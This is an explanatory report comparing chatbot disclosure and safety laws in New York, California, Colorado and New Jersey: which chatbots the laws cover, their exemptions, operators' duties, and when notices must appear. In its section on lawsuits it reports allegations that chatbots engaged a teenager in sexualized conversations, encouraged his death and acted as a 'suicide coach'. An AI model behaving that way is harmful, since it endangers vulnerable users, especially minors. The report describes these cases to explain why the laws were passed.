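# Chatbot disclosure and safety laws in New York, California, New Jersey and Colorado

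## What are chatbot disclosure and safety laws, and why did states pass them?

Chatbot disclosure and safety laws are US state statutes that regulate how artificial intelligence (AI) systems converse with the public. They require the company behind a chatbot to tell users that they are talking to software and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Most also require extra care with users under 18. New York enacted such a law in May 2025, and California followed in October. Both states have since added a second statute, and Colorado has passed its first. New Jersey has bills on the subject but no statute on companion chatbots, which are the focus of most of these laws.

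### Companion chatbots and their neighbors

A companion chatbot is an AI system built or able to sustain a human-like social relationship with a user. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), these systems usually converse naturally, remember earlier conversations and the user's preferences, and keep up a discussion of the user's personal life, often by asking unprompted personal questions. The best-known example is Character.AI, where people talk with artificial characters, and others include Replika and Nomi.

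A customer-service bot is easy to tell apart from these because the exchange ends once it has answered a question, such as one about a late parcel. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are harder to classify. People use them for homework, code and letters, but many also use them for long conversations about loneliness. CalMatters (2025) reported that California's first law, SB 243, covers ChatGPT, but other states' laws may not. According to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), some of the state laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the most popular chatbots, in language written with heavy input from technology companies.

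A legislature can define chatbots too narrowly or too broadly. A law that regulates only products sold as companions misses general assistants, including the one in the Raine case described below. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) points out that a law covering anything that "simulates conversation" may include old scripted customer-service menus. Even California's narrower wording is unclear in some cases. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) raises the question of whether a store's bot has "sustained" a relationship with a shopper who returns to it repeatedly.

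### How such a law works

A statute of this kind defines the chatbots it covers, sets duties for their operators, names an enforcer and sets a penalty. The operator is the person or company that makes the chatbot available to users. Eichen and Leong (2026) stress in *Chatbot laws* that the operator has these duties regardless of whose language model the chatbot uses. If a small company builds a companion app on a model licensed from a large laboratory, the small company is responsible for meeting the duties.

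New York's first law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, contains all four parts. It covers "AI companions" but, Newsday reported, not AI that businesses use for customer service or product information. An operator must tell users that the companion is not human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The operator must also make reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service, such as the national 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. The state attorney general enforces these duties. Violators face a civil penalty of up to $15,000 a day, which goes to a state suicide prevention fund.

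Other states' laws differ from New York's. California's SB 243 lets injured people sue the operator themselves (a private right of action) for damages of at least $1,000. Most states with such laws also impose extra duties for minors, such as limits on sexual content and on features that foster emotional dependence. New York's Article 47 has no extra duties for minors, which is one reason the state passed a second statute in 2026.

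### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court, alleging that the chatbot had engaged him in sexualized conversations and encouraged his death. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she sued for negligence, claiming that the company had designed an unreasonably dangerous product and had not taken ordinary care with minors. She also sued under strict liability, which allows a court to hold a maker responsible for harm from a product without proof of carelessness or bad intent.

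Google was also a defendant. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked there before starting the company, and in August 2024 Google rehired both and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that a court filing of January 7, 2026 showed Garcia had reached a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The companies also agreed to settle related suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described the agreement as a settlement in principle, with undisclosed terms and no admission of liability in the filings.

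Because the case settled, no jury decided whether Character.AI's product had caused a death, and no appeals court decided whether strict liability fits a chatbot. Lawyers disagree about whether it does. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted in JURIST, argues that strict liability assumes courts can weigh all the consequences of a new technology, and that it could discourage systems that do more good than harm. A statute that lists an operator's duties avoids part of this dispute, because the operator can read in advance what it must do and a court need only decide whether the operator did it.

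A second death also shaped the laws. Adam Raine, who was 16 and lived in California, had confided in ChatGPT, a general assistant, before he took his own life in 2025. His family is suing OpenAI and claims that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. By September 2026, NPR had found at least 75 lawsuits in federal and state courts over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws.

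Families brought these cases to state legislators. Garcia testified for SB 243 at several hearings, and after Raine's death the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, wrote to every member of the California legislature about chatbot safeguards. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* gives both deaths as reasons for the law, which passed 33 to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly. Despite that title, New York had acted five months earlier; the new part of California's law was its set of rules for minors. California's second statute, Adam's Law, bears Raine's first name. In Colorado, Cynthia Montoya approached lawmakers about safer chatbots for minors after the death of her 13-year-old daughter, Juliana, who had used Character.AI. Montoya's family was among those that settled.

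New York's first law came from bills that Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in the 2024 session, and the legislature included provisions from them in the state budget the next spring, according to her office's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (2025).

### How many young people use companions

Lawmakers had survey figures as well as individual cases. The most quoted figures come from *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online. The group reported that a large majority of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and that about half used one at least a few times a month.

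The 72% figure may overstate how many teenagers use chatbots for companionship. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) noted that the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters" but also counted tools like ChatGPT, so some of the 72% may have used a chatbot only for tasks like homework. A narrower figure from the same survey is probably a better measure of companionship. Robb, in *AI Companions Presentation*, reported that 33% of the 1,060 teenagers in the sample used companions for social interaction and relationships.

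Later surveys mostly measured chatbot use in general:

| Survey | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17 | Nearly a third use AI chatbots daily |
| Common Sense Media, published June 2026 | 1,204 children aged 9–17 | 86% use AI, nearly a quarter of them every day |
| Common Sense Media, published October 2026 | 1,211 children aged 9–17 | Nearly half of those aged 9–12 have used a chatbot or companion |

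Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reported the Pew result, and Common Sense Media (2026) reported the June one. The October result is somewhat at odds with the companies' own rules. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) notes that the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but more than a third of 9-year-olds have used one.

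These numbers don't measure harm. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that most children turn to chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious, and that how they use them is linked to their mental health. This link could mean that chatbots make some children's mental health worse, that unhappy children seek out chatbots, or both. There is also some evidence of benefit. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts.

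The case for a crisis protocol, an operator's set procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, depends less on how this debate is resolved. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or roughly 0.15%, discuss suicide on it in a given week. Whatever the chatbot's average effect on mood, its replies reach a very large number of people in danger.

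### The older model: California's bot law of 2018

States had passed laws on bots before, but to address a different problem. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force since July 2019, responded to concerns about automated accounts on social media. Steptoe's *No Bots About It* explains that the drafters wanted, in part, to prevent election interference, such as bots posting fake news on Twitter.

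The statute defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. Someone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California breaks the law only if they intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. They must also intend to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a commercial purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the act.

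A companion chatbot would rarely meet these conditions. Even if its messages claim to come from a real person who loves the user, SB 1001 probably does not apply unless somebody is using them to sell something or win a vote. Cooley's *California regulates online bots* notes that the act contains no enforcement mechanism of its own, though the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's general unfair competition law.

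The newer laws no longer consider the operator's intent. SB 243 requires an operator to notify users whenever a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Several states also require operators to repeat the notice during a long conversation, which would make little sense if fraud were the only concern. Someone who opens an app full of artificial characters already knows, at some level, that they are artificial, but the worry is that hours of warm and attentive conversation make the person less aware of it.

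The larger change is that disclosure is now only one of several duties. SB 1001 doesn't regulate what a bot says once whoever deploys it has disclosed that it is a bot, whereas the companion laws do, at least where suicide and minors are concerned. Some states still take the older, lighter approach. Maine's 2025 chatbot law, for example, requires clear disclosure but no crisis protocol.

### How far the laws have spread

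Eleven states had companion chatbot laws by June 2026, and Hawaii became the twelfth soon after. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) listed them on September 1: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol. Some counts are higher because trackers differ in what they include. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) adds Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, for a total of fifteen states with a chatbot law of some kind.

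The count of twelve states does not appear to have grown by early December 2026, since the autumn's important new laws came from New York and California, which were already included. Pennsylvania could be next. Its House passed a companion chatbot bill in September over a senior Republican's objection that it was invasive (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *House passes kids' chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*, 2026). The number of proposed chatbot bills has kept rising, from 98 in 34 states in late August to nearly 126 in 37 states in the November edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker (2026).

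New York's and California's second statutes are also stricter than their first. In 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he was concerned it could amount to a total ban on companion chatbots for minors. A year later he signed Adam's Law, which requires developers to assess the risks to children and undergo an independent audit. New York's Article 48 prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a chatbot interacts with a minor, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The four states' laws stood as follows on December 5, 2026.

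| State | Law or bill | Main subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Article 47 | AI disclosure and crisis protocol for all users | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| New York | Article 48 (S9051B) | Unsafe companion features for minors | Signed October 28, 2026; effective January 1, 2027 |
| California | SB 243 | AI disclosure, crisis protocol, some rules for minors | In force since January 1, 2026 |
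| California | Adam's Law (SB 1119) | A longer set of rules for minors, replacing those in SB 243 | Signed September 10, 2026 |
| Colorado | Chatbot Safety Act (HB 26-1263) | AI disclosure, crisis protocol, rules for minors | Signed May 29, 2026; effective January 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey | Bills only, among them A5607 | A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products | A5607 introduced October 5, 2026; no companion chatbot statute |

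## Which chatbots and companies does each law cover?

The laws differ in how they define the chatbots they cover. New York's Article 47 defines them by whether they simulate a relationship. California's two laws share a definition based on whether a chatbot can meet a person's social needs. Colorado's act and New York's Article 48 come much closer to covering any conversation with a machine, so they rely on exemptions to exclude ordinary business software.

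### The definitions

Article 47 is the narrowest. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an "AI companion" is an AI system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user. It must do so by all of these means:

- retaining information from earlier sessions, and the user's preferences, to personalize the exchange and keep it going
- asking questions about emotions that the user did not prompt and that go beyond a direct reply
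- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user

The relationship need not be romantic, because the definition includes platonic interactions and companionship. But the definition joins its three items with "and", so the law doesn't cover a product that does only two of them. Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws*, a guide for business owners, summarizes the coverage as companion-style AI and not basic chatbots.

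Most close cases will probably depend on whether the chatbot asks about users' feelings unprompted. Many chatbots remember earlier conversations, and most will discuss a user's divorce if the user raises it, but fewer ask about feelings on their own. An operator that stopped its chatbot from asking such questions would have a good argument that Article 47 no longer applied, even if users remained just as attached to the chatbot.

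That argument fails under Article 48. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural-language interface, written or spoken, that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition doesn't require the system to form a relationship with users, remember them or show an interest in their emotions, so it can cover chatbots that aren't designed as companions. It excludes old scripted menus because they aren't generative AI.

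Article 48 also includes every AI companion that meets Article 47's definition. Article 47's exclusions don't apply to Article 48, which has its own, mostly stricter exclusions.

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot in section 22601 of the Business and Professions Code (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). A companion chatbot has a natural-language interface, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", "including by" showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

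Under New York's Article 47, an operator can point to what it designed its chatbot to do, whereas California's law uses the word "capable", so a chatbot may qualify because it could meet a user's social needs, whatever its maker intended. The phrase "including by" in California's definition is less clear. It could mean that a chatbot must have human-like features and be able to sustain a relationship, or that these are only examples of how a chatbot might meet social needs. A chatbot that forgets every conversation is outside the law on the first reading but might be covered on the second.

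Adam's Law did not settle this. Its chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), refers back to section 22601, so both California statutes cover the same chatbots.

Colorado's term is "conversational artificial intelligence service". The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), which summarizes the act as enacted, describes this as an AI system that is accessible to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through adaptive text, images or sound. The definition doesn't require the service to meet a social need or form a relationship with the user. The word "primarily" does limit it, and a company could argue that its product primarily writes code or finds information and that conversation is only the way people operate it.

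### The exemptions

All four definitions exempt customer service bots, but their wording differs enough to change which bots are exempt. Article 47 excludes a system that a business uses solely for customer service, or strictly to give information about its products and its customers' accounts. California excludes a bot "used only for" customer service and certain other business purposes. It is not obvious whether that refers to how the business intends the bot to be used or how customers actually use it.

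Under a further condition in Article 48, the operator must offer the chatbot solely for customer service, and the chatbot must be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A shop's chatbot that tracks parcels but can also discuss breakups fails this condition, even if no customer has ever raised the subject.

The condition may be hard to meet for a bot built on a general-purpose language model. Operators usually keep such bots on topic with written instructions and filters, but a persistent user can sometimes get around these. The article has no exception for operators that took reasonable measures. It also leaves unclear whether a polite refusal to discuss the breakup counts as a response.

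The two New York laws also treat productivity tools differently. Article 47 excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that its product is excluded. Article 48 exempts such a tool only if the operator offers it solely for those purposes and it cannot answer off-topic questions. Neither law covers a business's internal systems, such as an in-house assistant for staff, and Article 48 exempts these even if they can answer off-topic questions.

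California exempts some video game bots and smart speakers, while New York has no exemption for either. In California, a game's bot is exempt if it can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A stand-alone speaker that works as a voice assistant is exempt if it neither sustains a relationship across interactions nor produces outputs likely to elicit an emotional response.

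Colorado's list is much the longest, and it grew as the bill advanced. The version first introduced in the Colorado General Assembly had six exemptions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), as the House amended it on April 20, had eleven. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* added a twelfth on May 5 and loosened two others. Senators adopted four more amendments on the floor three days later, so the signed act may differ in detail from the list at the committee stage, which was as follows:

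| Exempt in Colorado after the Senate committee stage | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Tools for developers or researchers | Design and marketing primarily for them |
| Shopping, ordering, payment and customer-service software | Design primarily for commerce |
| Bots on a narrow and discrete topic | Cannot produce sexually explicit output or maintain dialogue about suicide or self-harm |
| Business software | Design and marketing primarily for commercial use by businesses |
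| Speakers and device assistants | Cannot produce sexually explicit output or encourage dialogue about suicide or self-harm |
| A business's internal systems | Internal purposes only |
| Video-game features | Dialogue stays on the game |
| Theme-park and similar attractions | Dialogue stays on the attraction |
| Services used by entities under the federal health privacy law, HIPAA | Service is for such an entity |
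| Tools used by entities under Colorado's Health Care Availability Act | None further |
| Educational tools in a school setting | Specific and limited purposes; no design for emotional companionship |
| Features inside other software | No design for emotional companionship; not part of a social media platform; not itself a conversational AI service |

Colorado's customer-service exemption doesn't require a bot to stay on topic, so a shop's bot can discuss a breakup and remain exempt if the shop designed it mainly for commerce. The exemption for features inside other software is partly circular, because it covers a feature only if the feature is not itself a conversational AI service. BillTrack50's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), a machine-written summary on a page that records the signing, still lists the exceptions for developer tools, commerce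 and narrow topics.

Colorado's definition is so broad that the exemptions largely determine which products the law covers, as the title of Fox and Shah (2026), *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*, suggests. Many exemptions depend on what a product is "primarily" for, which a company can influence through its marketing as well as its engineering.

### Who is the operator?

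In every state, the duties fall on whoever provides the chatbot to the user. New York defines an operator as a person or business that provides a companion chatbot to a user. Article 47 also includes those who "operate for" a user, which Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* interprets as covering both operators and providers. California's SB 243 defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state.

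Colorado changed its bill to make clear that a business using another company's model counts as an operator. The introduced version defined an operator as a person that "develops and makes publicly available" the service, so a business could have argued that it had developed nothing. The enacted version also includes anyone who offers the service to a consumer.

It is less clear whether the model's developer is covered. If it only licenses the model to other businesses and has no contact with their users, it does not seem to be an operator in any of the three states. If it also runs its own public chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it is the operator of that chatbot in any state where the chatbot meets the definition. In Colorado, two companies could also be operators of the same service if one developed it and released it to the public and the other offers it to consumers.

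App stores are another unclear case. Colorado's House text excluded app stores and search engines that only provide access to a service, and the Senate committee's amendment kept that exclusion. Neither New York nor California has an equivalent. California's phrase "makes available" is loose enough for someone to argue that an app store is the provider of every companion app it lists, though that would be a strained reading.

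The definitions set no minimum for users or revenue, so a two-person startup can be an operator. However, Adam's Law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual gross revenue from its audits until 2032.

Adam's Law also narrows the group of operators in other ways. Most of its duties apply only to an operator that allows children to use the chatbot once it has determined their age. An operator that bars children must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. The law then exempts two kinds of organization altogether:

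- a university or other postsecondary institution that makes a companion chatbot available exclusively for educational settings
- an employer or other entity, when it makes one available exclusively to its personnel for use at work

The university exemption does not cover schools below university level. The exemptions also apply only under Adam's Law, so a university whose chatbot meets the definition in section 22601 is still an operator under SB 243 and must comply with that law's rules on disclosure and crisis protocols. Because the university exemption mentions universities but not their suppliers, a company that sells chatbots to universities may have to argue that it is not itself making them available to students.

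Colorado's act may also require some work from public bodies. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's final estimate of the act's cost to the state, *HB 26-1263* (2026), assumed that the governor's technology office would update its policies on AI services that state agencies use. The staff expected little extra work because few agency platforms have this kind of function.

Article 47 protects only people who use a companion for personal purposes within New York. Article 48 doesn't require personal use, so it also covers a pupil who uses a chatbot for a class assignment. It applies to users while they are physically in New York, including visitors, but not to New Yorkers who are traveling out of state.

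### Six products under the definitions

The table below applies the definitions to six products. It assumes that generative AI produces the replies in all six and that only the romance app is designed to ask unprompted questions about feelings. It also assumes that the game character cannot discuss anything outside the game and that the tutoring bot refuses questions unrelated to schoolwork. "Clear" means that the statutory text settles the answer, and "disputed" means that a company and an enforcer could each make a reasonable case. Colorado's answers use the exemptions as they stood after the Senate committee stage. New Jersey has no column because its bills, such as A5607, are not law.

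| Product | New York, Article 47 | New York, Article 48 | California, both laws | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance app that remembers its users | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) |
| General assistant such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude | Disputed | Yes (clear) | Disputed, probably yes | Disputed, probably yes |
| Shop's help bot that will chat about anything | No (clear) | Yes (clear) | Disputed | No (clear) |
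| Video-game character | No (clear) | Yes (clear) | No (clear) | No (clear) |
| Smart speaker | No (clear) | Yes (clear) | Disputed | Disputed |
| Tutoring bot | No (clear) | Disputed | Disputed | No in a school setting (clear); disputed at home |

General assistants matter most because so many people use them. Under Article 47, a maker can argue that it designed its assistant for work and study and that the assistant does not ask about feelings unprompted. An enforcer could respond that the assistant remembers its users, discusses their private lives at length and sometimes does ask about their feelings unprompted. The outcome would depend on evidence of how a particular version behaves, so a software update could change the outcome.

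California's text is less favorable to the maker. CalMatters reported that SB 243 covers ChatGPT, and this seems the better reading, since it is hard to argue that an assistant cannot meet social needs when people confide their loneliness to it. The productivity exclusion does not help the maker much either, because it applies only to bots used solely for productivity.

The best argument that Colorado's law doesn't cover a general assistant is that the assistant primarily does tasks. The exemptions weaken this argument, because legislators would have had little reason to exempt shopping software, coding tools and classroom aids if the definition covered only chatbots made for companionship. No exemption clearly fits a general assistant sold to the public.

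The states treat the shop's bot differently when a customer wanders off topic. The bot loses Article 48's exemption in New York but remains exempt in Colorado. In California, it might count as a companion if it can hold a warm conversation and recognize a returning shopper, but the shop would argue that it uses the bot only for customer service.

The exemptions for smart speakers are uncertain for a different reason. California plainly exempts a speaker that only sets timers, but one that invents bedtime stories may not qualify, because its output may be likely to elicit an emotional response. Colorado exempts a speaker only if it cannot generate sexually explicit output or encourage dialogue about suicide, which a company may find difficult to prove about a generative model.

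Neither New York nor California exempts the tutoring bot by name. Its operator could claim under Article 48 that tutoring counts as "research or technical assistance", which is plausible for help with a chemistry project but less so for reading practice with a seven-year-old. In California, coverage depends largely on whether the bot can meet a social need. The legislature seems to have assumed that a chatbot used for teaching can be a companion chatbot, since it exempted universities in Adam's Law.

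### Does Article 48 cover too much?

The industry objects that Article 48 covers educational and general-purpose tools that nobody would call companions. This is correct as a description of the definition, which, as the table shows, covers a general assistant, a speaker and a game character even if they don't simulate a relationship.

The breadth matters more because of the features listed as "unsafe." One is output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character that is human or alive. This would seem to include a generative game character who claims to be a medieval blacksmith and a history tool that lets a class interview Abraham Lincoln. Another is output implying that the chatbot has a professional relationship or an authority figure's role with the user, which could include a tutor that presents itself as the pupil's teacher.

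The bill's sponsors, led by Senator Gonzalez, could answer that Article 48 prohibits particular features rather than whole products. A tutoring bot can still teach children fractions as long as it does not pretend to be a person, flatter them or claim a relationship with them. An operator may keep those features for adults if it first determines, by a permitted method, that they are not minors. This answer works well for most schoolwork but less well for games and historical role-play, where the product is meant to pretend to be a person.

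There are also practical reasons for a broad definition. Adam Raine was using a general assistant, which Article 47 might not have covered. If a law depended on a simulated relationship, companies could avoid it by removing one feature that the definition requires and leaving the rest of the product unchanged. Article 48 makes this much harder, but it also covers some products that pose little danger.

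A narrower exemption for education or games could have reduced that burden without exempting general assistants. Colorado's list of exemptions includes both, with conditions about emotional companionship or staying on topic. New York's attorney general may write rules to carry out Article 48 and may add to the list of unsafe design features. The article does not expressly let the attorney general add exemptions, so a tutoring company or game studio that wants a dependable one may have to ask the legislature for it.

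## What must a chatbot tell its users, and how often?

New York, California and Colorado all require operators to tell users that a chatbot is not human, but they differ on who must get this notice and when. New York requires it for everyone who uses an AI companion. California requires it for an adult only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human. Colorado's rule, which starts on January 1, 2027, covers everyone and is stricter for minors.

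States that require repeated reminders usually set the interval at three hours. MultiState found in mid-2026 that Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island required reminders at that interval for all users, while California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon required them only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

### New York

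Section 1702 of New York's Article 47, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires operators to give users a "clear and conspicuous" notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The notice must state, verbally or in writing, that the user is not communicating with a human. This duty doesn't depend on the user's age or on how realistic the companion is, so an operator owes the notice even to someone who could not mistake the companion for a person.

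The opening notice "need not exceed once per day", so an operator may leave it out of a user's later conversations that day. The phrase is awkwardly placed, so an operator might argue that it also limits the three-hour reminders. That reading is weak, because the reminders would then almost never appear.

Operators can choose their own wording. An earlier bill in the New York State Senate would have prescribed the text of the notice and required any written version to be in bold capitals of at least 16-point type. The enacted law dropped both requirements. A companion chatbot could perhaps deliver the notice in character, although the attorney general might argue that the notice was unclear.

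New York also has a law requiring advertisers to disclose a "synthetic performer", a computer-generated figure that seems to be a human performer but is not recognizable as a real one (DLA Piper, 2026). The law covers visual and audiovisual advertisements but not audio ones. A company that promotes its companion app with a video of an AI-generated actor would therefore have to disclose this to viewers before they open the app.

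### California

California's SB 243 requires an operator to issue a clear and conspicuous notification that its chatbot is artificially generated and not human if a reasonable person interacting with it "would be misled to believe" that it is human. New York's law doesn't have this condition. SB 243 sets no time for this notice and doesn't require the operator to repeat it.

The reasonable-person condition is partly circular. If an app's sign-up page says that every character is artificial, the operator can argue that no reasonable person would be misled and that it therefore owes no further notice. This argument is weaker if a voice companion says it grew up in Ohio. It is also unclear whether a court would judge a child's conversation by what a reasonable adult or a reasonable child would believe.

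When an operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to disclose that the user is interacting with AI, even if no one would be misled. At least every three hours in a continuing interaction, the operator must also remind the minor that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York's notice does not include the advice to take a break.

Adam's Law deletes these rules for minors. From July 1, 2027, it requires a notice that the operator must reinforce "periodically during extended interactions", but it doesn't define "periodically" or "extended". According to the text on GovBuddy, the notice must tell the child that they are interacting with an AI system or receiving content from one, in language and a format appropriate to a child. The law separately requires usage reminders, and disclosures that a child is likely to notice and understand.

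The vaguer wording could require more frequent notices. Adam's Law limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. A three-hour reminder would never appear in a one-hour session, so an operator that kept the old interval would have to argue that an hour is not an extended interaction.

SB 243 also requires operators to tell all users, including adults, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The notice must appear on the app, the browser or any other format through which users reach the platform. Adam's Law leaves this requirement in place. Unlike the notice that the chatbot is artificial, this one doesn't have to be "clear and conspicuous", and SB 243 doesn't say when it must appear. A line on the log-in screen would probably be enough, though a parent who never opens the app might not see it.

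### Colorado

Colorado's act requires an operator to disclose to adult users that the service is AI at the start of a user's first interaction each calendar day and whenever the user asks. During a continuous interaction, the operator must also either repeat the disclosure at least every three hours or keep it visible throughout.

Colorado's rule for minors is less certain. The bill as introduced (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) let operators choose among a persistent visible disclaimer, a notice at the start and every three hours, and an answer when the minor asked. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff described the enacted duty as disclosing "persistently, repetitively, or responsively", which sounds like the same choice. But a third-party summary of the signed act treats the duties as cumulative. Under that reading, operators must show minors a constant notice on a screen, or play an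 intermittent one on a device without a screen, and must also give notices at the start of each interaction and every three hours.

The cumulative reading is probably right. The Colorado Department of Law's draft regulations, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), describe the persistent disclaimer as a requirement of the act for products with a screen. The staff's wording may be left over from the earlier bill.

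The draft is also much more specific about form than any of the statutes. A persistent disclaimer must:

- stay visible throughout the conversation, without any need to scroll, click or hover
- be distinct from the conversation, in type no smaller than the largest other text on the interface
- be in the language of the conversation or of the user's account settings

The notice could fill much of a phone screen, because its type size is tied to the largest text on the interface, which is often a heading. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* (2026) describes this rule slightly more loosely, as type at least as large as other interface text. On a product without a screen, the operator must play the notice louder than the conversation and repeat it whenever the user asks whether the service is human. Every notice must be in plain language and reasonably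 accessible to people with disabilities.

These details may have changed since the department filed the draft on August 11, 2026. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) listed a revised draft due by September 23 and a hearing on October 26. The act doesn't require rules on chatbots, but the attorney general thought they would make the duties clearer.

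### The broader notice that Colorado repealed

Colorado had earlier enacted a much wider disclosure duty. Its AI Act of 2024 dealt mostly with "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). But section 6-1-1704 applied to any AI system intended to interact with consumers. Whoever made such a system available had to tell each consumer that they were interacting with AI, unless a reasonable person would have found this obvious.

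That duty never took effect. The act was due to start on June 30, 2026, but the legislature replaced it only weeks before, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, repealed and reenacted the 2024 provisions. Section 6-1-1704 now covers what a company must tell someone after an automated system has contributed to a decision against them.

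SB 26-189 requires that people be told in advance that a covered decision technology is in use and how to request more information, according to a Future of Privacy Forum letter to the attorney general (FPF, 2026). This requirement depends on the technology's role in a decision, not on whether anyone converses with it. A landlord's chatbot could require the notice if it screens tenants, but not if it only answers questions about parking.

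Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, and the Chatbot Safety Act 15 days later. The second law again requires conversational services to tell users they are interacting with AI, but it exempts many products. A shop's help bot would have had to identify itself as AI under the 2024 act unless that was obvious, but neither 2026 act requires this when the bot is only helping a customer with an order.

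### Seven hours in three states

Suppose an adult and a 15-year-old each chat on a phone with a companion chatbot that all three states' laws cover. Both chat from noon to 7 p.m. without a pause. The operator knows their ages, and neither asks whether the chatbot is human. The table lists the notices the operator must show each of them.

| Law | Adult | 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | "Not a human" notice at noon, 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. | The same |
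| California, SB 243 as in force in December 2026 | Suitability warning; AI notice only if a reasonable person would be misled | Suitability warning; AI disclosure; reminder at 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| California, with Adam's Law from July 1, 2027 | As above | Suitability warning; AI notice repeated "periodically"; usage reminders |
| Colorado, from January 1, 2027 | AI notice at noon, then either at 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. or visible throughout | AI notice visible throughout; probably also separate notices at noon, 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. |

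Under Adam's Law, the 15-year-old's session would end at 1 p.m. by default. To allow a seven-hour chat, a parent with a linked account would have to raise both the session limit and the two-hour daily limit. If the parent raised only the session limit, the chat would still end at 2 p.m. If no parent's account is linked, nobody can change either limit.

Adam's Law could also change the rules for adults in California. It lets an operator avoid determining ages if it gives every user the children's protections. Adults on such a platform would get the periodic notices, and would face the time limits until the operator actually knew they were not children.

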